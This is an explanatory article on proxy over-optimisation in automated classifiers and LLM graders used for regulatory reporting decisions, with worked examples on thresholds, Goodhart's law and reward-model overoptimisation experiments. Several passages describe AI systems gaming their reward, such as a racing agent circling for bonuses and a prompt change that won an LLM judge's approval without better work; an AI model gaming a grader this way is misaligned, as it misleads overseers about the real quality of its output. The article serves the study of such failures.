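# Proxy over-optimisation in automated graders and classifiers used for regulatory decisions

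## What do these systems decide, and what are they scored on?

Many laws require companies and public bodies to report certain events to an authority, such as a payment that looks like money laundering, a patient's bad reaction to a medicine, or an image of child abuse on a server. Deciding whether this duty applies in a particular case is called the reporting decision. Cases can run into the millions, so institutions use software for much of the sorting, and developers build and judge that software by a measurable proxy for what the law is meant to achieve. Proxy over-optimisation means pushing the proxy so far that further gains in it no longer improve the outcome it stands for, or make that outcome worse.

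The US federal rule *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR) requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the money comes from crime. The bank normally has 30 days from first detecting the facts to file the report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other financial firms filed 4.8 million of these reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. A separate requirement to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day produced 21.5 million reports. Banks use classifiers to help identify suspicious transactions because "reason to suspect" is harder to program than a cash threshold.

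Drug makers have a similar duty to report side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers the use of AI to process side-effect information for reporting. The company stays responsible for its reports whatever technology it uses. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires online platforms to report child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, a national reporting channel, "as soon as reasonably possible" after they have actual knowledge of the facts.

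### Targets, proxies and labels

The target is what the decision is meant to achieve. For suspicious activity reports, FinCEN describes this as providing "highly useful information" to law enforcement and national security agencies. A bank cannot measure a report's usefulness on the day it files, because an investigator may open the report years later or never. Developers therefore score the system on a proxy, a signal they can measure now, such as agreement with past decisions by the bank's analysts.

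FinCEN has to rely on proxies too. About 1,400 users of its search tool answered a satisfaction survey, and 91% of those who query the data called the results valuable, though FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. The same review gives a more objective figure: 11.7% of the investigations opened by the criminal arm of the US tax service began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that governs these reports. Banks can't learn from either figure which of their own reports were useful.

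A classifier assigns each case to a category, here "report" or "do not report". It typically gives the case a score and flags it if the score passes a fixed level, called the reporting threshold. Developers check the classifier against a reference label, which is the best available verdict on a case and usually comes from expert review. A grader scores the output of a person or another system. A grader built from a large language model is called an LLM judge.

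Even the best labels available for scoring a classifier may be wrong. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (Bhatt and Sharma, 2026) tested money-laundering classifiers on Bitcoin transactions whose labels came from a private firm's rules of thumb and from law-enforcement intelligence. The paper calls these labels "necessarily imperfect" and points out that real compliance teams work with the same kind.

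| Term | Bank | Drug maker | Online platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting decision | Does this run of transfers call for a suspicious activity report? | Does this patient's letter describe a reportable reaction? | Does this upload have to go to the CyberTipline? |
| Target | Investigators receive every reportable scheme, with facts they can use | The regulator learns of every reportable reaction in enough detail to assess it | Investigators receive every reportable case, with enough detail to find the child |
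| Proxy | Agreement with analysts' earlier filings | Score on letters that staff coded last year | Number of reports sent |
| Classifier | A model that flags accounts above a set score | A model that sorts incoming letters | A model that sorts uploaded images |
| Grader | An LLM judge that marks the written account in a draft report | A program that scores how fully a summary covers the letter | A program that scores moderators' decisions against the written policy |
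| Reference label | A senior investigator's verdict on the full file | The agreed verdict of two safety physicians | The verdict of trained reviewers |

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, described the general problem at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, well before anyone applied it to software. The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Central banks had each chosen the measure of the money supply that had tracked inflation most steadily, and had begun to use it to guide policy. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that the relationships then broke down, most severely for the measures the banks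 had chosen. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version in 1997, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". Her "target" is the proxy, the number people aim at.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; earlier version presented in 1974), he argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more the indicator will attract "corruption pressures" and distort the process it is meant to monitor. His claim about distortion goes further than Goodhart's, because it concerns damage to the work being measured as well as to the indicator.

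In Campbell's example, efforts to raise police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, corrupted both the statistic and the justice process. In the reprint, Campbell (2011), he describes police departments that raised the rate by not recording complaints until they had solved them. Some also used plea bargains to give burglars lighter sentences for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including burglaries they had not committed. He adds that the unrecorded complaints were hard to check because no independent record of them existed. A reporting system's omissions are similarly hard to detect if nobody looks at the cases it left unreported.

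Goodhart's and Campbell's laws are warnings about a tendency, not theorems. Goodhart called his a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. How far a given proxy diverges from its target depends on how the two are related and how hard someone optimises the proxy.

### Three places where optimisation enters

**Developers tune the classifier against a test score.** The FDA's draft distinguishes the data used to build a model, the data used to choose between candidate versions, and the test data used to measure the finished product. Test data should be independent of the rest, for instance by coming from a different clinical trial or health system. They lose that independence once developers use the test score to adjust the model, because some of the later improvement in the score will come from quirks of those particular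 cases. The FDA therefore asks companies to justify any overlap between the test data and the rest. It also asks how well the method that produced the reference labels performs, since a high score against poor labels is little evidence that the classifier is accurate.

**The people or models being judged adapt to how they are judged.** For example, a customer who knows about the $10,000 cash reporting rule can deposit $9,500 on several different days. Banks call this structuring, and they still find it. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that suspected structuring was among the patterns banks identified in a FinCEN analysis of suspected human smuggling. Under the reporting rule, a transaction designed to evade the requirements is itself a ground for a report.

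People respond to learned classifiers in the same way, although the threshold is less visible. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a formula to honest data and then publishes it. People who want a better score alter their data, weighing the gain against the cost of faking. Other things equal, they most alter the features that the formula weights most heavily. If the cost of faking rises with the square of the alteration, doubling the weight on a feature quadruples the error that faking adds through it. The model assumes that people know the formula. Few money launderers do, but they can learn something about it from which transactions draw questions.

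AI systems adapt more literally when training rewards them for a score. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026) describes a simulated racing boat that learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. When developers use an LLM judge's marks to train a language model that drafts report narratives, they create the same kind of pressure.

**The institution adapts to what its regulator counts or punishes.** Under the US banking rule, a bank that files a report has broad protection from liability for the disclosure, while a bank that fails to file may have broken the law. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025 for several kinds of violation. A compliance officer can reasonably conclude that one needless report does the bank little harm and one missed report may do it great harm. The proxy then becomes avoiding misses that an examiner could find,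 and the easiest way to improve it is to lower the threshold. Campbell cites a job centre that rated its staff by cases handled and got quick, ineffective interviews. When offices rated staff by placements instead, staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place.

### One million complaints

In an invented example, a company receives 1,000,000 complaints in a year and is legally required to pass some of them to an authority. The prevalence, the share of complaints that are truly reportable, is 0.5%, or 5,000 complaints. The classifier has a recall of 90%, meaning it reports 90% of the reportable complaints, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it does not report 99% of the others.

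| | Truly reportable | Not reportable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports | 4,500 | 9,950 | 14,450 |
| Classifier does not report | 500 | 985,050 | 985,550 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix. The precision, which is the share of reports that are correct, is 4,500 / 14,450, or 31%. More than two-thirds of the reports are false, even though the classifier wrongly reports only 1% of harmless complaints.

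The reason is the size of the two groups. Harmless complaints outnumber reportable ones by 199 to 1, so 1% of the harmless group is 9,950 complaints, nearly twice the whole reportable group. In general, with prevalence *p*, recall *r* and specificity *s*:

precision = *p r* / (*p r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*))

At a prevalence of 5%, the same classifier would have a precision of 83%. At 0.5%, it would need a specificity of about 99.55% for half its reports to be correct. The authority that receives the reports therefore learns little from a specificity figure unless it also knows the prevalence.

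Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The classifier gets 98.96% of complaints right, while a program that never reports anything gets 99.5% right despite missing all 5,000 reportable cases. A team that optimised only for accuracy would have reason to prefer the program that reports nothing.

The table is complete only because the example is invented. A real company sees its 14,450 reports and may learn the outcomes of some of them. The 500 misses are among the 985,550 unreported complaints, about one in every 2,000. To estimate how many it missed, the company would need to have experts label a sample of those unreported complaints.

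### Telling over-optimisation from other failures

The classifier above makes 10,450 mistakes a year, which could all occur without over-optimisation. Some reportable complaints read like harmless ones, and some customers leave out a fact needed to classify their complaint correctly. Any classifier working on incomplete information will make some ordinary errors like these.

A badly chosen threshold is a different fault, because the classifier's scores may still be sound. Suppose the company kept the same classifier but raised the threshold, which lowered recall to 80% and raised specificity to 99.8%. It would then miss 1,000 cases and send 1,990 false reports. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false report. Bhatt and Sharma add up both kinds of error, weighting a miss 10 or 25 times as heavily as a false report. The higher threshold gives a lower total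 at a weight of 10 (11,990 against 14,950) but a higher one at 25 (26,990 against 22,450).

Drift is change after deployment, either in the cases or in how their features relate to the right decision. In Bhatt and Sharma's Bitcoin data, the illicit share of labelled transactions fell from 14.3% in early periods to 5.3% in later ones. That fall would cut the precision of a classifier with 90% recall and 99% specificity from 94% to 83%, with no change to the software. When they fixed the threshold on past data and applied it to later transactions, the cost of errors was often nearly double, or more than double, the cost under the best threshold for those later transactions. They attribute the increase mainly to outdated thresholds rather than to a loss of predictive accuracy. The best threshold can only be identified in hindsight, so no institution could have avoided all of the extra cost.

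Pressure on the proxy causes over-optimisation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines over-optimisation as using a metric to improve a system to the point where further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". Suppose the complaints team tries thirty revisions and keeps each one that raises recall on the same held-out set. Recall on that set rises from 90% to 96%. Experts then label a large new sample of complaints from the same months, and recall on that sample is 89% at the same specificity. Drift cannot explain the difference because the complaints come from the same period, and ordinary error would have lowered both figures. A new threshold could recover some recall, but only by producing more false reports.

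Drift and proxy over-optimisation overlap when people adapt to a classifier. If a money launderer changes his habits because of the classifier, the cases it sees have changed, which counts as drift, but they have changed in response to the proxy. A monitoring chart may look the same whether customers have changed banks or criminals have changed tactics. The remedy differs, because criminals can learn to evade the retrained model too.

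## Why does optimising a proxy pull it away from its target?

Manheim and Garrabrant identify four mechanisms by which a proxy can diverge from its target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often operate at once. Telling them apart matters because a remedy for one may not work for another. Better labels, for example, reduce regressional error but do little to stop a determined money launderer from evading detection.

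### Four mechanisms

Regressional divergence comes from ordinary measurement error. If a bank's analysts investigate only the 100 accounts with the highest risk scores, some of those accounts will have high scores because they are risky and others because chance details pushed their scores up. The 100 accounts are therefore less risky on average than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

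Extremal divergence occurs when optimisation moves into a range where the proxy has a different relationship to the target. Suppose a classifier trained on household accounts learns that more transfers mean more risk. The accounts with the most transfers may belong to payroll companies, which send thousands of harmless payments a month. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes regressional error as the easier problem, because Bayesian statistics can correct a score for a known amount of noise. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the relationship changes sharply outside the familiar range.

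Causal divergence arises when an institution tries to improve a proxy that correlates with the target but doesn't cause it. Longer narratives in suspicious activity reports may be more useful because a thorough investigation produces both length and useful facts. If a bank tells its staff to write at least 800 words, the reports get longer without the investigations becoming more thorough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned score, gives a similar example in which longer answers are no better.

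In adversarial divergence, someone with different aims acts on the proxy. A money launderer who splits his deposits to evade a bank's reporting rule already wanted to avoid reports before the bank chose that rule. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe "cobra effects", in which an institution's own incentive creates the problem. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if a bank pays a software vendor for each confirmed alert, the vendor may split one scheme into ten alerts.

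### Normal error slows the gain without reversing it

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let V be the true quality of a draft report, measured from the average draft, and let E be a grader's error, so that the grader's score is U = V + E. Assume that V and E are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero. The expected true quality of a draft with score *u*, written E[V | U = *u*], then lies on a straight line:

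E[V | U = *u*] = *u* × cov(U, V) / var(U)

Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities move together. Because the error is independent of quality, cov(U, V) is just var(V), and var(U) is var(V) + var(E). This gives:

E[V | U = *u*] = *u* × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and the grader's error has a standard deviation of 5. The fraction is then 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. A draft that scores 20 points above average is expected to be 16 points better than average, and one that scores 40 above is expected to be 32 points better. The gap between score and expected quality doubles from 4 points to 8, but the expected advantage in quality doubles too. If the grader's error had a standard deviation of 20 points, the fraction would be only 0.2, and the expected advantage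 of the 40-point draft would drop to 8 points.

The target therefore rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. A team that keeps raising the score under these conditions will overstate its success but won't make its reports worse.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) report in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that as the cut-off for selection gets stricter, the correlation between score and target among the selected cases shrinks towards zero, even while their average target value keeps rising. For example, a bank's highest-scoring accounts may be its riskiest as a group, although the scores are a poor guide to which of them is riskiest.

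The formula fits a grader of written narratives better than a classifier of cases, because whether a case is reportable is a yes-or-no question and does not follow a bell curve. The assumption of independence is also doubtful for both kinds of system. For example, the vagueness of a complaint may both hide a serious injury and mislead the classifier.

### What makes the target fall

Dropping independence is enough to change the result. Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the slope for normal errors that are correlated with the target, which in the notation above is:

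(var(V) + cov(V, E)) / (var(V) + var(E) + 2 cov(V, E))

Suppose an LLM judge gives high scores to confident boilerplate, and staff tend to write boilerplate when they have few facts. The judge then overrates the worst drafts most. If true quality V has a variance of 100, the judge's error E has a variance of 400, and their covariance is −150, the slope of true quality on score is −50 / 200, or −0.25. A draft that scores 40 points above average is then expected to be 10 points worse than average. This can happen only if the errors vary more than true quality does. A judge that bad would also fail on an ordinary sample of drafts, so a competent validation team should catch it.

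Faults that appear only among the highest scores are harder to catch. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When such an error is added to a target with a much lighter tail, an extremely high total is far more likely to come from a huge error than from a huge target value. They prove that, as the cut-off rises, the expected target among the selected cases approaches the average of all cases, even when error and target are independent, so any gain from selecting at a lower cut-off disappears. If the independent error instead has a sufficiently light tail and the target has no upper limit, the expected target grows without limit.

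An invented example shows how a rare, large error can pull a proxy away from its target. A grader marks drafts perfectly, except that a software fault adds 100 points to one draft in every 1,000, regardless of quality. True quality again has a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Lowest accepted score (points above average) | Accepted drafts that have the fault | Average true quality of accepted drafts (points above average) |
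|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 22.7 |
| 30 | 43% | 18.9 |
| 40 | 97% | 1.3 |

Raising the standard from 20 to 40 points removes nearly all the benefit of grading. A validation sample of 200 drafts would have an 82% chance of containing no faulty drafts, so the grader would probably look perfect. The fault here has a fixed size, but a true heavy tail always includes larger, rarer errors, so no cut-off is high enough to avoid them.

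Selected cases can also end up worse than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, score and target are negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur with low target values, and the expected target falls to its lowest possible value as the score grows.

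It is unclear whether automated graders have heavy-tailed errors in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are graders trained on human ratings of AI output. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and used one to score another 16,000 texts from a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. A classifier whose score runs from 0 to 1 cannot have heavy-tailed errors in the strict sense, because the scale limits the size of every error.

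Yet graders without heavy tails also lead to over-optimisation in experiments, and the next section describes the measured curves. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and target are not independent. In one of their examples, a grader is exactly right about very good and very bad drafts but makes large, normally distributed errors on middling ones. Although the grader is unbiased at every level of quality, the highest scores go almost entirely to middling drafts that it happened to overrate, so beyond a certain point a higher score no longer means a better draft. Reporting systems could easily have this pattern, since experts agree about obvious cases and disagree about borderline ones.

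An optimiser can exploit a flaw within its reach even when the scale is bounded. If some phrase earns a worthless draft the maximum mark of 1.0, a search for high marks will tend to find that phrase.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise definition of a proxy that could mislead an optimiser. They work with policies, which are rules for acting; here a policy is a rule for deciding which cases to report. A proxy and a target are hackable if there are two available policies that they rank in opposite orders. In symbols, with J₁ for the expected proxy score and J₂ for the expected target score, there are policies π and π′ such that:

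J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

As an example, suppose the proxy for the invented company with a million complaints is the total number of errors, and the target counts a missed report as ten times as bad as a false one. Lower numbers are better in the last two columns.

| Policy | Missed reports | False reports | Total errors (proxy) | Weighted cost (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 500 | 9,950 | 10,450 | 14,950 |
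| Higher threshold | 1,000 | 1,990 | 2,990 | 11,990 |
| Never report | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

If the company can choose only between the two thresholds, the proxy is unhackable, because the higher threshold does better in both columns. Adding the policy of never reporting makes the proxy hackable, because that policy has fewer total errors than the lower threshold but a much higher weighted cost. Hackability is still "far from a guarantee of hacking", as Skalse and colleagues put it. Here, a company that minimised total errors would still pick the higher threshold, which is also the best policy on the target.

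Their main theorem concerns much larger sets of policies, including those that decide partly at random. Over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the target does, or if either the proxy or the target gives every policy the same score. Both scores are weighted sums of how often each action occurs in each situation, so when policies can be chosen freely and neither condition holds, some small change in policy improves one score and worsens the other. For the company, a change that prevents one missed report and adds five false ones increases total errors by four but reduces the weighted cost by five. Restricting the choice to policies that already score well on the proxy does not help, because such changes exist among those policies too.

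Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. Skalse and colleagues show that they allow an unhackable proxy that neither ranks all policies equally nor copies the target's ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that, roughly, the policies must differ in more than one direction. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that prefers one of them either agrees with the target or contradicts it. A company that picks from twenty fixed thresholds is in the finite case. The theorem implies that a safe simplified proxy exists, but not that the company's proxy is one.

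These results rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show that any particular optimiser will find the bad policies or that limited optimisation will do harm. They also assume that the values of individual decisions can be added up. That is doubtful for reports, because an investigator who already has 500 accounts of a scheme gains little from the next one. When the value of a report depends on the others, the proof no longer applies directly, but this does not make a count of errors a safer proxy.

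*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that is easier to apply. Optimising a proxy counts as reward hacking only if the optimised policy does worse on the target than a base policy. For a bank, the natural base policy is its current system, so the test is whether the new classifier does worse on the target than that system.

### Weights, selection and prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to optimise an AI system. Training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Selection generates several outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the grader scores highest. Prompt optimisation rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives with each case. A drug company could use any of these methods to improve a model that drafts side-effect reports.

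Wahi measures how far each method moves the system with the KL divergence, which is zero when the old and new systems give outputs the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ. Keeping this distance small provides some protection. If the grader's errors span a range of width *M*, moving the system a distance *d* can change the average gap between proxy and target by at most *M*√(*d*/2). With *M* = 1, a distance of 0.02 limits the change to 0.1. Selection from *n* candidates moves the system a distance of at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For 16 candidates this is 1.84, which limits the change to 0.96, almost no protection on a scale from 0 to 1.

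Distance alone does not determine which method is riskier, however, as Wahi shows with a system that has three equally likely outputs. All three are worthless, but the grader mistakenly gives the second a mark of 1 and the others 0. One method can change the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a distance of 0.280 from the original system. Another can change them to 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267, a distance of only 0.013. The first method moves the system about twenty times as far, but it lowers the average mark from 0.333 to 0.15 because it makes the wrongly marked output less likely. The second raises the average mark to 0.4 without making any output better. If each method can also leave the system unchanged, the worst overstatement is 0.333 for the first and 0.4 for the second.

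A larger example has five outputs, with marks and true quality both between 0 and 1. Average true quality starts at 0.31. When the grader overrates two rare, poor outputs, selecting from more and more candidates first raises true quality to 0.68 and then lowers it to 0.10. A simple model of prompt changes, which can shift the outputs' probabilities only a limited distance in one direction, ends with true quality at 0.60. When the grader instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, the same model lowers true quality to 0.04. These are exact calculations on invented numbers, so they show that such results are possible but not how common they are.

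Wahi also reports that, in a working system, a prompt change raised the rate at which an LLM judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Reading the new prompt would not have revealed its effect on the work.

The distance between the old and new versions of a classifier is easy to measure if its only outputs are "report" and "do not report". The company can run both versions on the same cases and count the changed decisions. But when reportable cases are rare, that count is as misleading as overall accuracy. Losing all 4,500 of the complaints classifier's correct reports would change only 0.45% of its decisions. A company that tries many versions and keeps the best is also using selection, which inflates the chosen version's test score, as a later section explains.

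### When the people being judged adapt

So far the cases have stayed fixed while the developer optimised. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), like Hennessy and Goodhart, models people who change their own data in response to a classifier. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant, sees it and may alter his features, at a cost, before Jury classifies him. Contestant gets +1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so he will alter his features if doing so turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their features before the alterations.

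Suppose a bank clears businesses without a report if they can document enough years of trading. Genuine businesses have traded for more than five years, and forging papers for each extra year costs 1 unit. If the bank sets its cut-off at five years, every fraudster with more than three years will forge the rest. If it raises the cut-off to seven, only businesses with more than five real years will find it worthwhile to reach the cut-off, and the classifier is accurate again.

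Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal cut-off of this kind from labelled examples. The cost must be "separable", which roughly means that it depends on the difference between what the old and new features are worth. With this cut-off, genuine businesses with six years must now also pay for a seventh, an expense that Jury's score does not include.

For more general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that local optima, which are classifiers that no small change would improve, are also hard to find. Both results concern the worst case, and a particular bank's problem may be much easier.

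Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assigned a penalty to changing each of 15 features. The penalty for removing a web link was high, for instance, because the link is often the point of the spam. They then simulated spammers who adapted to the classifier. Their method was more accurate than a standard one even when the spammers adapted only a little and the assumed penalties were partly wrong. Because the adaptation was simulated, the experiment is weaker evidence about how real spammers respond.

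The model suits some reporting systems better than others. Patients who write to a drug maker about a side effect usually have no reason to disguise it. Money launderers do, but they rarely see the classifier, and the bank can only guess how hard it is for them to disguise their activity. Hardt and colleagues still warn against relying on secrecy, because details of the classifier can leak. Their measure of success also suits these systems poorly, because it counts a missed report and a false one as equally bad.

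Perdomo and colleagues introduced the performative prediction framework in 2020. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), the framework relies on assumptions about how smoothly the data change when the classifier changes, and does not need a model of what each person wants. Its central concept is performative stability. A classifier is stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces.

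For example, a bank might retrain its system every quarter and reset the cut-off above which it flags transfers. Launderers respond by sending smaller sums, so the best cut-off for the next quarter is $4,000 plus half the present one. Starting from $10,000, the bank moves to $9,000, then $8,500, then $8,250, and approaches $8,000. Retraining at $8,000 changes nothing, because $4,000 plus half of $8,000 is $8,000. If each dollar of change in the cut-off moved the next best cut-off by more than a dollar, retraining would never settle.

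Perdomo and colleagues identify conditions under which retraining does settle at a point where the classifier's measured error is close to the minimum. Thousands of unconnected customers may respond gradually enough to meet these conditions, but a single criminal network that moves all its business to another bank overnight will not. The theory also assumes that each round of retraining uses correct labels. A bank that finds out only whether the transfers it flagged were criminal may settle on a cut-off that looks stable because nobody checks the transfers below it.

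### Gaming and real improvement

Adaptation is not always a problem. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement according to what would have happened to the outcome if the person had changed their features. Gaming changes the classifier's prediction but not the outcome it is meant to predict, while improvement changes the outcome for the better. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) gives the example of a student who raises a test score by studying and so learns the material.

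Splitting drug money into small deposits is gaming, because the money still comes from crime. If staff at a drug maker's call centre learn to ask every patient for the dose and the date because a grader rewards complete reports, that is improvement, because the regulator receives facts it can use. If the staff enter a plausible dose without asking, the grader's score rises by the same amount, but the report becomes misleading.

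The score does not show which of these responses occurred, so an institution that wants improvement has to know which features affect the outcome. *Gaming Helps!* cites a result that designing incentives for improvement is at least as hard as causal inference, or working out what causes what. For example, a bank that rewards its branches for interviewing more customers would need to know whether interviews make reports more useful, or whether serious cases lead to both more interviews and better reports.

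## How large does the gap grow in controlled experiments?

Measuring the gap between a proxy and its target requires a true score for every output, and buying hundreds of thousands of human judgements is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) avoids this expense by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treating its scores as the true ones. This let the researchers measure both proxy and target scores as they optimised harder. Several later experiments use the same design.

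### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues optimised a version of GPT-3, called the policy, that had 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and answered everyday requests. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers. They kept a tenth of these labels for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, much as a company might train a grader on its experts' past verdicts.

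They then optimised the policy against each proxy by best-of-*n*, which selects the highest-scoring of *n* candidate answers, or by reinforcement learning, which uses the proxy's scores to update the policy's weights over many steps.

Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, introduced in the previous section, to measure how far optimisation had moved the policy. It is the average natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, taken over the optimised policy's answers. It behaves like a squared distance, so they report their results using its square root, *d*. For best-of-1,000, the KL divergence is log 1,000 − 999/1,000, or 5.91, which makes *d* about 2.43.

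### Where the true score peaks

Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Two short formulas fit the gold score *R*, counted as the gain over the original policy:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects the size of the gain from optimisation, and β reflects how fast that gain shrinks. Both depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, which is the extremal mechanism described in the previous section.

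For best-of-*n*, the slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*, so the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It falls to zero at *d* = α/β, twice as far out. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log *d*, so the gain peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β*d*. It falls to zero about 2.7 times as far out. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

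With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* formula gives these results:

| Candidates (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak comes at about 147 candidates. The decline after it is slow because the distance grows only with the logarithm of *n*. With a worse proxy, the peak comes much earlier. If β were 0.5, it would come at about six candidates.

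Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence for the same gain but reached a higher peak, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

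Their averages don't show how much the results vary between questions. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it was an answer about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

The true score often rises and then falls under optimisation, but not always. Wahi points out that a grader that adds the same amount to every score still ranks outputs perfectly, so selecting by it does no harm. He also cites work on conditions under which the true score falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. Developers therefore cannot assume that early optimisation is always safe.

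### Better graders and more labels

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, as the proxy's number of parameters grew. In reinforcement learning α stayed the same, so the true score peaked later. Making the policy larger had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than a smaller one because it started with a higher true score, but that score peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between the proxy and true scores was almost identical.

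More labels also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the final gold score substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not improve it. A compliance team with a few hundred expert verdicts can't make up for the shortage by reusing them.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one for the gain that a given amount of data can support. Let *M* be the number of comparisons, *K* the KL divergence allowed, σ the standard deviation of true quality and *p* the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If true quality follows a bell curve and answers are independent, then no method can gain more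 than:

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

The gain is limited by how far the policy moves or by how much information the labels contain, whichever is smaller. With *p* = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the data limit by only about 40%. Developers should let the policy move further only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because any extra movement exploits the proxy's errors. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain.

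A grader's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well it works as a training signal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained LLM judges to compare short stories, then used them to train story-writing policies. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on a fixed set of stories, but policies trained with them reached a lower peak performance in seven of eight matched settings.

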